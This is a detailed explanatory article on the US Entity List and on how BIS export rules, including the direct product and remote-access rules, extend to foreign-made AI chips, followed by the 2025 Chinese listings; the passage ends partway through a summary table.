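# The US Entity List and the reach of US chip export rules over foreign-made products

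## What US export law covers and who enforces it

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's register of foreign companies, institutes and other parties that may not receive goods subject to US export law without a licence. About 3,400 parties were on it in September 2025, some 1,100 of them Chinese, according to The Sun's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. A listing restricts only goods over which the United States claims jurisdiction. The most advanced computer chips are made mainly in Taiwan, and many of the machines in the factories there are Dutch or Japanese. Much of US export law on chips since 2020 has been intended to extend US jurisdiction to such foreign-made goods.

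### The agency, its rules and the statute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, maintains the Entity List. It also writes the export rules for most goods outside the arms trade, decides on licence applications and investigates violations. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under § 730.3, which CustomsMobile reprints, the EAR covers items with both civilian and military applications, purely civilian items, and some purely military ones that do not warrant control under the State Department's separate arms regulations. People in the trade often call the EAR the "dual-use" rules, although that term describes only the first of these groups.

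BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act, which the president signed on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's defence authorisation law. The statement of policy in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter permits export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy. The controls must also be necessary, either to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US security, or to further US foreign policy. The Act authorises one list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. BIS cites both powers in the preambles to its rules, including *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

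The Act also exempts BIS from the notice-and-comment procedure that most US regulators must follow, so it can put a rule into effect before taking public comments. BIS filed a major rule on data centres on 16 November 2026, and it was in force on 19 November. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text with BIS, according to BIS (2026).

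### Items, codes and movements

Under the Act, an "item" is a commodity, software or technology. The Nvidia H200, a chip that data centres use to train and run AI models, is an item. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a blueprint or a process recipe in an engineer's email.

BIS puts the items it most wants to control on the Commerce Control List and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips such as the H200 fall under ECCN 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Codes that begin with 3B cover the machines that make and test chips. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are called EAR99. Most ordinary goods are EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

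A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction. Officials judge applications under a review policy set in the rules. The policy may be case-by-case review, which presumes neither approval nor denial, or a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve.

The licence rules apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Shipping an H200 from California to Singapore is an export, and sending it on from Singapore to China is a reexport. An in-country transfer occurs when the chip stays in Singapore but goes to a new user or is put to a new use. The rules also cover information. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, even though nothing has left the country.

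### Four kinds of control on one chip

Whether an H200 needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, what the buyer will do with it and who the buyer is.

In October 2022, BIS created ECCN 3A090 to control high-performance chips. It measures performance by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, these chips can qualify for easier treatment if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are under both limits.

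The licensing policy for a chip depends on its destination as well as its code. For China, the January rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips under those limits. To qualify, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and that total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers receive. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample of each shipment. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. An H200 shipped to China from any other country still faces a presumption of denial, as does one bound for a buyer elsewhere whose parent company is headquartered in China.

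In November 2026 BIS extended the destination control to five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion, meaning the movement of chips to users or uses that the rules do not allow. They are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) spares companies with US headquarters, or a US parent, from this requirement if the exporter files reports. (The rule writes "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier ones wrote "AI"; an executive order changed the term.)

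The same November rule contains the end-use control. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H200s could therefore rent time on them in another country. BIS now requires a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries and includes China. An H200 scores under 21,000 TPP, so it takes at least 572 of them to cross the threshold. A centre that already has the chips also needs a licence to take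 on such a customer, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer. Recommendation engines for online shops and social media are exempt.

The last control, which includes the Entity List, depends only on who the party is. On 23 November 2026 BIS listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, three of them with "Megaspeed" in their names, over concern about the diversion of advanced chips through Southeast Asia. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported the additions in *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒*. A listing can also affect goods much less advanced than an H200, since an EAR99 item that could otherwise go to Malaysia without a licence may need one when the buyer is on the list.

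These controls apply together, so an exporter who meets every January condition for selling H200s to China still cannot use the easier policy if the end-use or end-user rules prohibit the sale.

### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs chips like the H200 largely in the United States, with design software from American suppliers, but owns no factory that could make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a contract manufacturer or "foundry", builds the circuits on silicon wafers in Taiwan. The lithography machines that project the circuit patterns come from ASML in the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron of Japan supplies equipment that coats and develops the wafers, and American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers. The foundry, or a specialist packaging firm that may be in another country,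 then joins the finished chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, much of it South Korean. Server makers elsewhere mount the packaged chip on boards.

A finished chip may never enter the United States before it is sold. If US law covered only goods made in the United States or exported from it, TSMC could ship chips to Shanghai without US permission. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) says chips need special rules because many of the ones BIS wants to control come from manufacturers outside the United States that rely on US software, technology or tools.

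*Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), a set of BIS answers to exporters, discusses a chip that a US company designs at home and foreign contractors make and assemble on American equipment. BIS concluded that when certain specially marked companies on the Entity List are party to the deal, US law covers the chip through both its design and the equipment, either of which would be enough, provided that the technology and the equipment fall under the codes the rule names.

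Under the January 2026 policy on China, only exports from the United States are eligible for case-by-case review. A seller who wants that review for H200s made in Taiwan must therefore send them to China through the United States, where a laboratory has to test a sample of the shipment before it leaves.

### What "subject to the EAR" means

The legal test for all of this is whether an item is "subject to the EAR", which is to say within BIS's jurisdiction. § 734.3 of the regulations, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sets out what qualifies:

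- **Items in the United States.** This includes goods in a foreign trade zone and goods merely passing through on their way from one foreign country to another.
- **US-origin items, wherever they are.** An American-made machine remains subject to the EAR after twenty years in a German factory.
- **Foreign-made items with enough controlled US content.** The threshold is usually 10 or 25 percent of the item's value, depending on the destination. For some items any amount is enough.
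- **Foreign direct products.** These are certain foreign-made items that someone produced with specified technology or software, or in a plant, or with major plant equipment, that is itself a product of such technology or software.

An H200 chip in a Californian warehouse is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States. In Taiwan, the same chip is a foreign-made item, even though it was designed in the US, and BIS claims jurisdiction over it mainly under the direct product rules.

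Published information and the results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR. Neither are items that another agency controls exclusively, such as weapons under the State Department or reactor equipment under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, a distinction made in § 734.2. Whether it needs one depends on the controls on the item, destination, end use and parties involved. If a foreign-made chip is not subject to the EAR, its maker can sell it to a company on the Entity List without a BIS licence.

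### The phrase "US-origin technology"

BIS has expanded US export law by bringing more and more foreign-made items under it, while keeping US-origin items as a separate class. Press accounts often incorrectly describe the recent rules as a wider definition of "US-origin technology".

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Items subject to the EAR* (2001) already put US-origin items in one paragraph and American parts inside foreign products in another. Practising lawyers make the same distinction. Holland & Knight (2024) treats US origin as one basis of jurisdiction and foreign-made items as a separate matter. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) says the December 2024 rule expands the EAR's jurisdiction to additional items made outside the United States, and BIS also writes of extending jurisdiction.

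Unlike an item's origin, which is fixed, its coverage under a direct product rule can also change with the customer, because BIS aims each of these rules at particular combinations of items, destinations, end users and end uses. A Dutch machine might be subject to the EAR when shipped to a factory in China but not when shipped to one in Germany. Such rules can also reach products with no US-origin content, as a legal commentary on Mondaq points out, so "US-origin" would be a misleading label for them.

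No 2025 rule appears to have amended a definition of "US-origin technology". The closest change was in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022), which made one correction concerning the term "U.S.-origin technology and software". After that correction, each direct product rule states that it relates to technology or software of US origin, according to *Export Control Rules on Foreign Made Goods to Be Amended*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule on the checks that foundries and packaging firms must make (BIS, 2025). According to the BIS announcement, that rule updated the definition of "advanced-node integrated circuit", and the change concerned memory chips. The BIS release on the March 2025 listings gives as a reason for listing 27 Chinese entities that they had acquired, or tried to acquire, "U.S.-origin items" in support of China's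 military modernisation.

Writers who use the phrase loosely generally have one of three changes in mind:

- **The direct product rules of December 2024** brought under the EAR certain foreign-made chipmaking equipment that depends on US technology, when it is bound for arms-embargoed countries or for specially marked companies on the Entity List.
- **The direct product rule of January 2025**, part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, covered certain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) produced abroad on chips made with US technology, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains, but BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.
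- **The Affiliates Rule of September 2025** extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own by at least 50 percent, which widens the set of restricted buyers and leaves the origin of goods alone, and BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027.

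## How a company is put on the Entity List and what a listing does

The End-User Review Committee decides on all changes to the Entity List. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate. Any member may start the process by sending a proposed addition to the committee's chair, who comes from Commerce. The committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless every member agrees to wait. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out these procedures, and CustomsMobile's August 2026 reprint has the same voting rules.

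Adding a party requires a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote. If only the four standing departments vote, three can add a company, and any one can block its removal. A department that loses a vote may appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president.

The White House may intervene in a listing decision without waiting for an appeal. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Commerce about press reports that the Trump administration had blocked BIS from listing more than 100 companies flagged as possible security risks (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

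### The standard for listing

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires the committee to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has acted, is acting, or poses a significant risk of acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. The committee does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. In September 2025, for example, BIS listed four Chinese companies with "NetForward" in their names because they posed a risk of evading export controls and diverting goods to parties already on the list.

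Section 744.11 gives examples of conduct that meets the test, including supporting terrorism, supplying conventional weapons in ways contrary to US interests, and obstructing an end-use check, in which US officials confirm that goods went where the buyer said they would. A company can also meet the test through no fault of its own if its government keeps preventing these checks. BIS may not use the section to list a US person.

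A 2008 rule in the Federal Register expanded the grounds for adding parties to the Entity List. In 2012 Commerce began to treat human rights abuses as a reason for listing, but it listed no one for them until October 2019, when it added companies over the repression of minorities in Xinjiang. Judge Gregory Katsas recounted this history in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the main appeals court ruling on the list.

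BIS can also list an address without a name if the address presents a high risk of diversion. The licence requirement then applies to anyone using that address, whatever name is on the order. A trading company therefore gains less by closing and reopening under a new name in the same office.

### Publication

After the vote, BIS drafts an amendment to the EAR and publishes it in the Federal Register. The committee's decision counts as clearance by all its member departments, including any that voted against it, so the amendment skips the usual interagency review. BIS does not have to invite comments first, and the procedure does not require anyone to warn the company or hear its side. The rule that added the NetForward companies, BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), took effect on 12 September 2025, four days before its publication date.

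The committee can also choose not to publish a listing, and BIS may instead tell a particular exporter that sales to a certain party need a licence. The trade calls this an "is informed" letter. BIS may give the notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. An exporter therefore cannot rely on the published list alone. Only exporters that receive the notice have to comply with it, so a competitor may be free to sell to the same customer.

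### One entry, field by field

The September 2025 rule added Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a Chinese chip company. Its entry appears under the heading for China and contains the following.

| Field | Shanghai Fudan's entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics Co., Ltd. |
| Aliases | Five, including "FMSH" and "Fudan Micro" |
| Addresses | Nine, in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen |
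| Licence requirement | All items subject to the EAR, with references to §§ 734.9(e)(2) and 744.11 |
| Footnote | 4 |
| Licence review policy | Presumption of denial |
| Federal Register citation | Volume 90, 16 September 2025 |

Exporters check their customers against the names, aliases and addresses, usually with software that looks for matches. Companies in the same group often have separate entries. For example, Shenzhen Fudan Microelectronics has its own entry, and its only address is a set of rooms also listed in Shanghai Fudan's entry.

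A company can also have entries under several countries. BIS listed Fudan's Hong Kong affiliate under China, Singapore and Taiwan, and the logistics company Smart Mail Services under Iran and the United Arab Emirates. BIS therefore counted 32 entities in the rule, although it added only 29 different parties. Entity List totals are often counted this way.

The licence requirement usually covers even EAR99 goods, but a few entries are narrower. The entry for the Russian company Daltransgaz, for example, covers only items for use in certain projects. Shanghai Fudan's entry is marked with footnote 4, which applies one of the direct product rules, so its licence requirement also covers some chips and other items made outside the United States. The committee gave the company this mark because it was involved in producing high-performance chips, including for AI.

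BIS usually reviews licence applications under a presumption of denial, but the policy varies by entry. Some Russian entries have a flat policy of denial, though for the Perm Powder Plant, BIS considers ordinary food and medicine case by case. BIS listed the Aerospace Information Research Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences over connections to companies that support China's high-altitude balloon programme, but it gives case-by-case review to exports that support US government-backed use of American land-imaging satellite data.

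BIS gives its reasons for listing a company in the introduction to the rule that added it, which can be found through the citation in the company's entry. It wrote that Shanghai Fudan and its affiliates had acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items in support of China's military modernisation, and had directly supplied the Chinese military and security services. It also wrote that Shanghai Fudan had supplied technology to Russian military users. The introduction gives no dates, products or transactions for these claims. Entries gain a citation with each amendment, and the one for Northwestern Polytechnical University, which BIS listed in 2001, has eight.

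### What changes for sellers and for the listed company

Suppose a Californian company sells laboratory instruments that are EAR99. Before a Chinese chip designer is listed, the company can probably ship the instruments to it without a licence. After the listing, the company needs a licence if the designer is the purchaser, the end user, or a consignee at any stage. Selling through an unlisted distributor does not remove this requirement if the company knows the goods will end up with the designer.

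The seller also loses most licence exceptions, such as those for low-value shipments and replacement parts, which are standing permissions to ship controlled goods without applying for a licence. Under § 744.11, the seller may use an exception only if the listed company's entry allows it. Section 744.16 keeps a few available for aviation safety items going to listed Indian and Pakistani parties. The direct product rule for footnote 1 companies (Huawei and its affiliates) is less strict and allows any exception whose ordinary conditions the seller meets.

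A reseller in Germany faces the same requirement if it holds the Californian instruments, because they are still subject to the EAR. It can sell the Chinese company a German-made instrument without a BIS license, unless US parts or a direct product rule make that instrument subject to the EAR too.

The listed company does not have to return what it has already bought. But it may struggle to maintain American machines, because spare parts, software updates and unpublished repair instructions can all need a licence.

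BIS usually includes a "savings clause" for goods already on their way. Under the September 2025 rule, shipments that were aboard a carrier on 12 September to fill an actual order could continue under the old conditions if they arrived by 14 October. Goods still in the seller's warehouse did not qualify, even if the customer had paid.

### What a listing does not do

A listing makes a company subject to specific licence requirements, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025). It does not freeze the company's bank accounts or prevent it from selling to Americans. Warren's letter therefore overstates the law when it uses the common description of listed companies as "banned from doing business with the United States". BIS's *Can I purchase items from a company that is listed* explains that the agency's jurisdiction is limited to exports, reexports and in-country transfers,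 and that a listing affects shipments to the listed party. An American company may therefore buy circuit boards from a listed factory, but if it sends the factory an unpublished design for those boards, it is exporting technology and may need a licence.

Other US lists have different effects, and a company can be on more than one.

| List | Who keeps it | Selling to the company | Buying from the company |
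|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | Licence needed, usually for everything subject to the EAR | No restriction |
| Military End-User List | BIS | Licence needed for a specified set of items | No restriction |
| Unverified List | BIS | No licence exceptions; the buyer must sign a statement before shipments that need no licence | No restriction |
| Chinese military companies | Pentagon | No export restriction | Limits on Pentagon contracts and purchases |
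| Specially Designated Nationals | Treasury | US persons barred from almost all dealings | Also barred; assets under US jurisdiction frozen |

The End-User Review Committee also decides who goes on the Military End-User List, using the same voting rules. The Unverified List is for parties whose reliability BIS could not confirm through end-use checks. Export controls also overlap somewhat with Treasury sanctions, since BIS (2024) set export licence requirements for certain people and companies that the Treasury had sanctioned.

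People most often confuse the Entity List with the Pentagon's list, but being on the Pentagon's list does not in itself block chip sales to a company. Commerce approved sales of about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list. Some of the approved buyers were added only after they had their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It is unclear how many of the chips reached China.

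### How often BIS grants licences

A licence is still possible after a listing, and BIS said in announcing its September 2025 Affiliates Rule that exporters "can always apply". In practice, licences have become very hard to get. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 counts only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025. BIS describes these as unusual cases, such as companies winding down operations in sanctioned countries.

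The same report puts the Biden administration's total at more than 2,100, most of them for Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. That is roughly 44 a month over four years, compared with fewer than two a month in 2025, so the older number is a poor guide to what a listed company can expect now. It may be high partly because the rules were, and still are, more lenient for some sales to Huawei. Section 744.11 provides for case-by-case review of foreign-made items that support telecom equipment below the 5G level.

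BIS uses these figures to argue that it has ended the "rubber-stamping" of applications. The report gives the number of approvals but not how many companies applied or were refused, so readers cannot calculate an approval rate. Exporters may have stopped applying for sales they expected BIS to refuse. BIS has also been working more slowly. According to Warren's letter, it processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025, 20 percent below the 2019 to 2023 average, and took 62 days on average, compared with 38 in 2023. (BIS instead compares the 62 days with 60 in 2024 and a statutory benchmark of 90.) But a 20 percent fall in overall output cannot explain a drop of more than 95 percent in monthly approvals for listed companies. Most of the drop must come from stricter decisions or fewer applications, and the published numbers do not show how much each contributed.

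The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires BIS to send Congress an annual report on licence applications for parties in arms-embargoed countries, including China, that are on the Entity List or the Military End-User List. BIS must list the applicant, item, end user, estimated value and decision for each application, and must also report the results of end-use checks. Export Compliance Daily (2025) wrote that Congress acted out of concern that BIS was approving too many exports of advanced technology to China.

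The first report to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee was due by 19 August 2026. The law keeps the details of individual applications confidential. It does not give aggregate statistics the same protection, but it does not require BIS to publish them.

Despite this confidentiality, the chip approvals for Tencent and the others are public because Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) cites the chairman's powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

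### Getting off the list

A listed company may write to the committee's chair at any time to ask for removal or a change to its entry. The 2008 rule made this right explicit. The chair passes the request to all the member departments, which vote under the same 30-day deadline. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the conduct that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. Removal requires a unanimous vote, so the company must persuade every department, including the one that proposed the listing. A department can appeal the result to a higher committee, but the company cannot, and the decision is final within BIS.

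Some requests for removal succeed. In November 2025 BIS removed one Chinese entity, along with six aliases associated with another. KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025) attributes this to a committee review and to commitments to improve export compliance. The committee must also review the list regularly on its own initiative, checking names and addresses and whether the original reasons for each listing still apply. Such a review can lead to small corrections, as when the September 2025 rule deleted two Moscow addresses from the entry for Intertech Rus, a Russian company, but left the company on the list.

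### Why courts rarely intervene

Changji Esquel Textile runs a cotton-spinning mill in Xinjiang for the Esquel Group, a shirt maker. In July 2020 the Commerce Department added it and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List over abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, and accused Changji of using forced labour. Changji denied the accusation and petitioned for relief, then sued in 2021 while still on the list.

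A company that objects to a US agency's decision would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court overturn a decision that is arbitrary or lacks enough evidence. The Export Control Reform Act rules out such suits over nearly everything BIS does under it. A company can still claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but it must show that the agency plainly exceeded its authority and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. An ordinary mistake about the law or the facts is not enough. The appeals court in Washington has compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a long, last-minute throw in American football that usually fails.

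Changji's main argument was that the wording of the Act gave Commerce no power to list anyone for human rights abuses. One clause requires Commerce to list foreign persons who are a threat under a particular policy, which covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear only in a separate part of the Act's policy statement.

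In July 2022 the court rejected this argument. Katsas cited another clause that lets Commerce take any other action necessary to carry out the Act so long as no law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of the Act's stated purposes, and nothing in the Act forbids using the Entity List for that purpose. Changji's lawyers had also conceded that Commerce could probably create a separate list for human rights abusers, which made it hard to argue that using the existing one was clearly illegal. The court added that judges owe the executive extra deference on foreign affairs and national security.

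Changji also argued that Commerce had not given the "specific and articulable facts" that § 744.11 requires. The court doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever support an *ultra vires* claim. Even if it could, Katsas wrote, the judges would not examine the evidence or the quality of the explanation, because doing so would restore the kind of review Congress had ruled out. The committee must still meet the listing standard, but a company has almost no way to make a court check whether it did.

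A coalition of rights groups welcomed the decision. In UHRP's *D.C. Circuit Court Upholds Commerce Dept. Sanctions Against Luxury Shirt Maker*, a lawyer for one of the groups said the court had rejected the first challenge to the use of the list against forced labour. The court decided only that Changji was unlikely to win on its statutory and regulatory claims and so could not have a preliminary injunction. It did not find that the company had used forced labour. Just Style reported that Esquel later said it and Commerce had been unable to reach a resolution.

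According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. et al v. Raimondo et al* (2021), Changji accused the officials of exceeding their authority. Its complaint also included a claim under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, the right to fair procedure before the government takes away liberty or property. The appeals court did not decide the due process claim because Changji did not rely on it when asking for the injunction.

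The due process objection to the Entity List is that a company can lose its American suppliers overnight without having seen the evidence or had a chance to answer it. Its only appeal is to the committee that listed it, where a single department can block its removal. The government can reply that Congress exempted these decisions from the usual procedures, that the company can ask for removal, and that its suppliers can apply for licences. There is also a practical argument for secrecy, since a company with advance warning could stock up on the goods that BIS wanted to keep from it.

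The risk of stockpiling is a good reason not to warn a company before listing it, but it doesn't justify denying the company an independent hearing afterwards, when there is nothing left to stockpile. Licensing is also a weak substitute for a hearing, since BIS approved only 16 new licences in nine months. Removal works best for a company willing to change its conduct, while a company that disputes BIS's facts has to convince the same departments that voted on its listing.

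## The Chinese companies added in 2025 and the listings since

In 2025 BIS issued seven rules that added 183 entries to the Entity List, 131 of them under China. About a third of the Chinese entries concerned chips, AI or supercomputers. The last rule took effect on 8 October 2025, and BIS then made almost no changes to the list for more than a year. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation over Nvidia chips that may have gone to China, and six other companies in Southeast Asia.

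### January 2025

The Biden administration listed 140 entities in December 2024 and issued three more rules before it left office on 20 January. The first, BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), took effect on 6 January and added 13 entities: 11 under China, one under Burma and one under Pakistan.

Four of the Chinese companies supply military electronics. BIS wrote that Chengdu RML Technology had provided the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with precision-guided missiles and satellite communication systems. It said Yaguang Technology Group, also known as Sunbird Yachting, and its subsidiary had sold the PLA electronic components. The other seven entities include two optics institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research centre in Shenzhen. BIS tied these seven to hypersonic weapons, to software that models weapons damage, and to "military-civil fusion",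 China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian and military sectors. It did not specify which of the seven had done what. All 11 Chinese entries have a presumption of denial, and none has a footnote.

BIS issued the other two rules on 15 January, and both took effect the next day. The law firm Thompson Hine counts 27 companies across the two. One of the rules, BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), added 16 entities, 14 under China and two under Singapore. They included the chip designer Sophgo, which was already under scrutiny over chips that TSMC had made for it. BIS said that the companies had helped to develop advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes, that they supplied Chinese public security bodies, and that they might divert goods to Huawei. In its announcement BIS also accused them of "acting at the behest of Beijing" to build up domestic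 chip production.

All 16 entries have a presumption of denial and footnote 4. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers to Chengdu Suanfeng, but the entry on the list is for Chengdu Suanze.

The last Biden rule, in the Federal Register (2025), added 11 entities, all under China. Ten are AI companies, seven of them with "Zhipu" in their names. Zhipu is a Beijing developer of large language models. BIS listed the ten for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research, but gave no example of a military project. The eleventh, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, also known as RSLaser, was helping to develop lithography technology for advanced chip factories in China. Licence applications for all 11 face a presumption of denial. BIS gave none of them footnote 4, so the direct product rule attached to that footnote applies to Sophgo but not to Zhipu.

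### March 2025

On 25 March the Trump administration announced its first additions, 80 entities in two rules. The smaller rule, also titled *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), took effect that day and dealt with AI and supercomputers. It added 11 entities under China and one under Taiwan, all with footnote 4.

Six of the 12 are subsidiaries of Inspur Group, a large Chinese cloud computing and server company. BIS had listed the parent in March 2023 but not these subsidiaries, so for two years exporters could deal with them under the ordinary rules. BIS wrote that they had acquired or tried to acquire US-origin items for supercomputer projects serving the Chinese government or military. Four more companies, including Nettrix and Suma Technology, had worked on Chinese exascale supercomputers, which can perform a billion billion calculations a second. They had also manufactured for Sugon,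 a server maker that BIS listed in 2019. BIS set a policy of denial for license applications involving these ten companies, which is stricter than the usual presumption of denial.

The remaining two are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. BIS accused them of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes, and set a presumption of denial for licences to export to them. BAAI said it was shocked, Nukta reported, and the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of using military issues as a pretext to politicise trade and technology.

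The larger rule, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), took effect on 28 March. It created 70 entries, 42 of them under China, and most had little to do with AI chips:

- **Military research and aerospace (27).** This group includes the Air Force Engineering University and the Chengdu Aircraft Design and Research Institute. BIS used almost the same wording about hypersonic weapons and military-civil fusion as in the rule of 6 January.
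- **Quantum technology (7).** Two of these companies, both called Scikro, had supplied listed parties and Chinese defence organisations with dilution refrigerators, which cool quantum computers to very low temperatures.
- **Pilot training (3).** BIS linked these companies to the Test Flying Academy of South Africa, which it had listed in 2023, and to the training of Chinese forces with Western and NATO expertise.
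- **Huawei's supply chain (2).** The rule describes Singleton (Suzhou) Electronics and Suzhou SIP Hi-Tech as selling to companies that supply Huawei and other listed parties.
- **Iran (2).** BIS accused Mohammad Reza Rajabi and the associated Silk Road Trading Company of trying to obtain American goods for Iran's defence industry and drone programmes.
- **Pakistan (1).** Zibo Topred, a trading company, had contributed to Pakistan's nuclear activities outside international safeguards.

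In its press release, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), BIS accuses the two Suzhou companies of selling to listed parties, "including Huawei", which would put them one step closer to Huawei than the rule does. The rule's version is safer to use because the rule is the legal document.

### September and October 2025

The rule of 12 September added 32 entries, 23 of them under China. Seven of the 23 belong to the Fudan Microelectronics group. BIS gave footnote 4 to only two companies in the rule, Shanghai Fudan and Sino IC Technology, because they were involved in producing high-performance chips. License applications for every Chinese entry face a presumption of denial, apart from the satellite data exception already described.

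BIS also listed GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology (Shanghai), writing that they had acquired American chipmaking equipment for two subsidiaries of SMIC without the required licence. This accusation is more specific than most because BIS identified the type of goods, the recipients and the missing licence.

The other Chinese additions included three biotechnology companies that BIS thought might divert goods to the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, and two software companies with customers in the Chinese defence industry. BIS listed the National Time Service Center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences over military space activities and quantum technology. It also listed three logistics companies that it accused of diverting goods to sanctioned parties, including the Iranian military.

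In the September 2025 rule, the companies that BIS listed mainly over Russia were Indian and Turkish, along with a trading company in the United Arab Emirates that BIS accused of supplying both Russia and Iran. Among the companies it listed under China that year, BIS cited Russia only for Shanghai Fudan, as an additional reason.

A third rule called *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) took effect on October 8. It contains 29 entries, of which 19 are under China, nine under Turkey and one under the United Arab Emirates. All the Chinese entries relate to Iran or to armed groups it supports.

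BIS based many of these listings on parts found in recovered drones. Countries in the Middle East had recovered drones flown by Iranian proxies, including the Houthis, and found American electronic components inside. BIS wrote that ten Chinese companies had helped to buy some of those components. Around 7 October 2023, the Israeli military recovered drones used by militants including Hamas, and BIS listed five more Chinese companies over parts in those drones. Another company, Goodview Global, belonged to a network that supplied drone parts to front companies for Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

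The last three Chinese entries are addresses in Hong Kong, two of them neighbouring rooms in one Mong Kok building. BIS associated them with the procurement network of Emily Liu, whom the Treasury had sanctioned for supporting an Iranian electronics maker. The licence requirement for the addresses is narrower than the one for the named companies, covering only items on the Commerce Control List and certain EAR99 items. Licence applications for all 19 entries face a presumption of denial, and none of the entries has footnote 4.

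### The total for 2025

Counting every entry under the country where BIS placed it gives these figures.

| In force | All entries | Under China | Chinese entries with footnote 4 | Main Chinese names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 13 | 11 | 0 | Peng Cheng Laboratory, Yaguang |
| 16 January | 16 | 14 | 14 | Sophgo |
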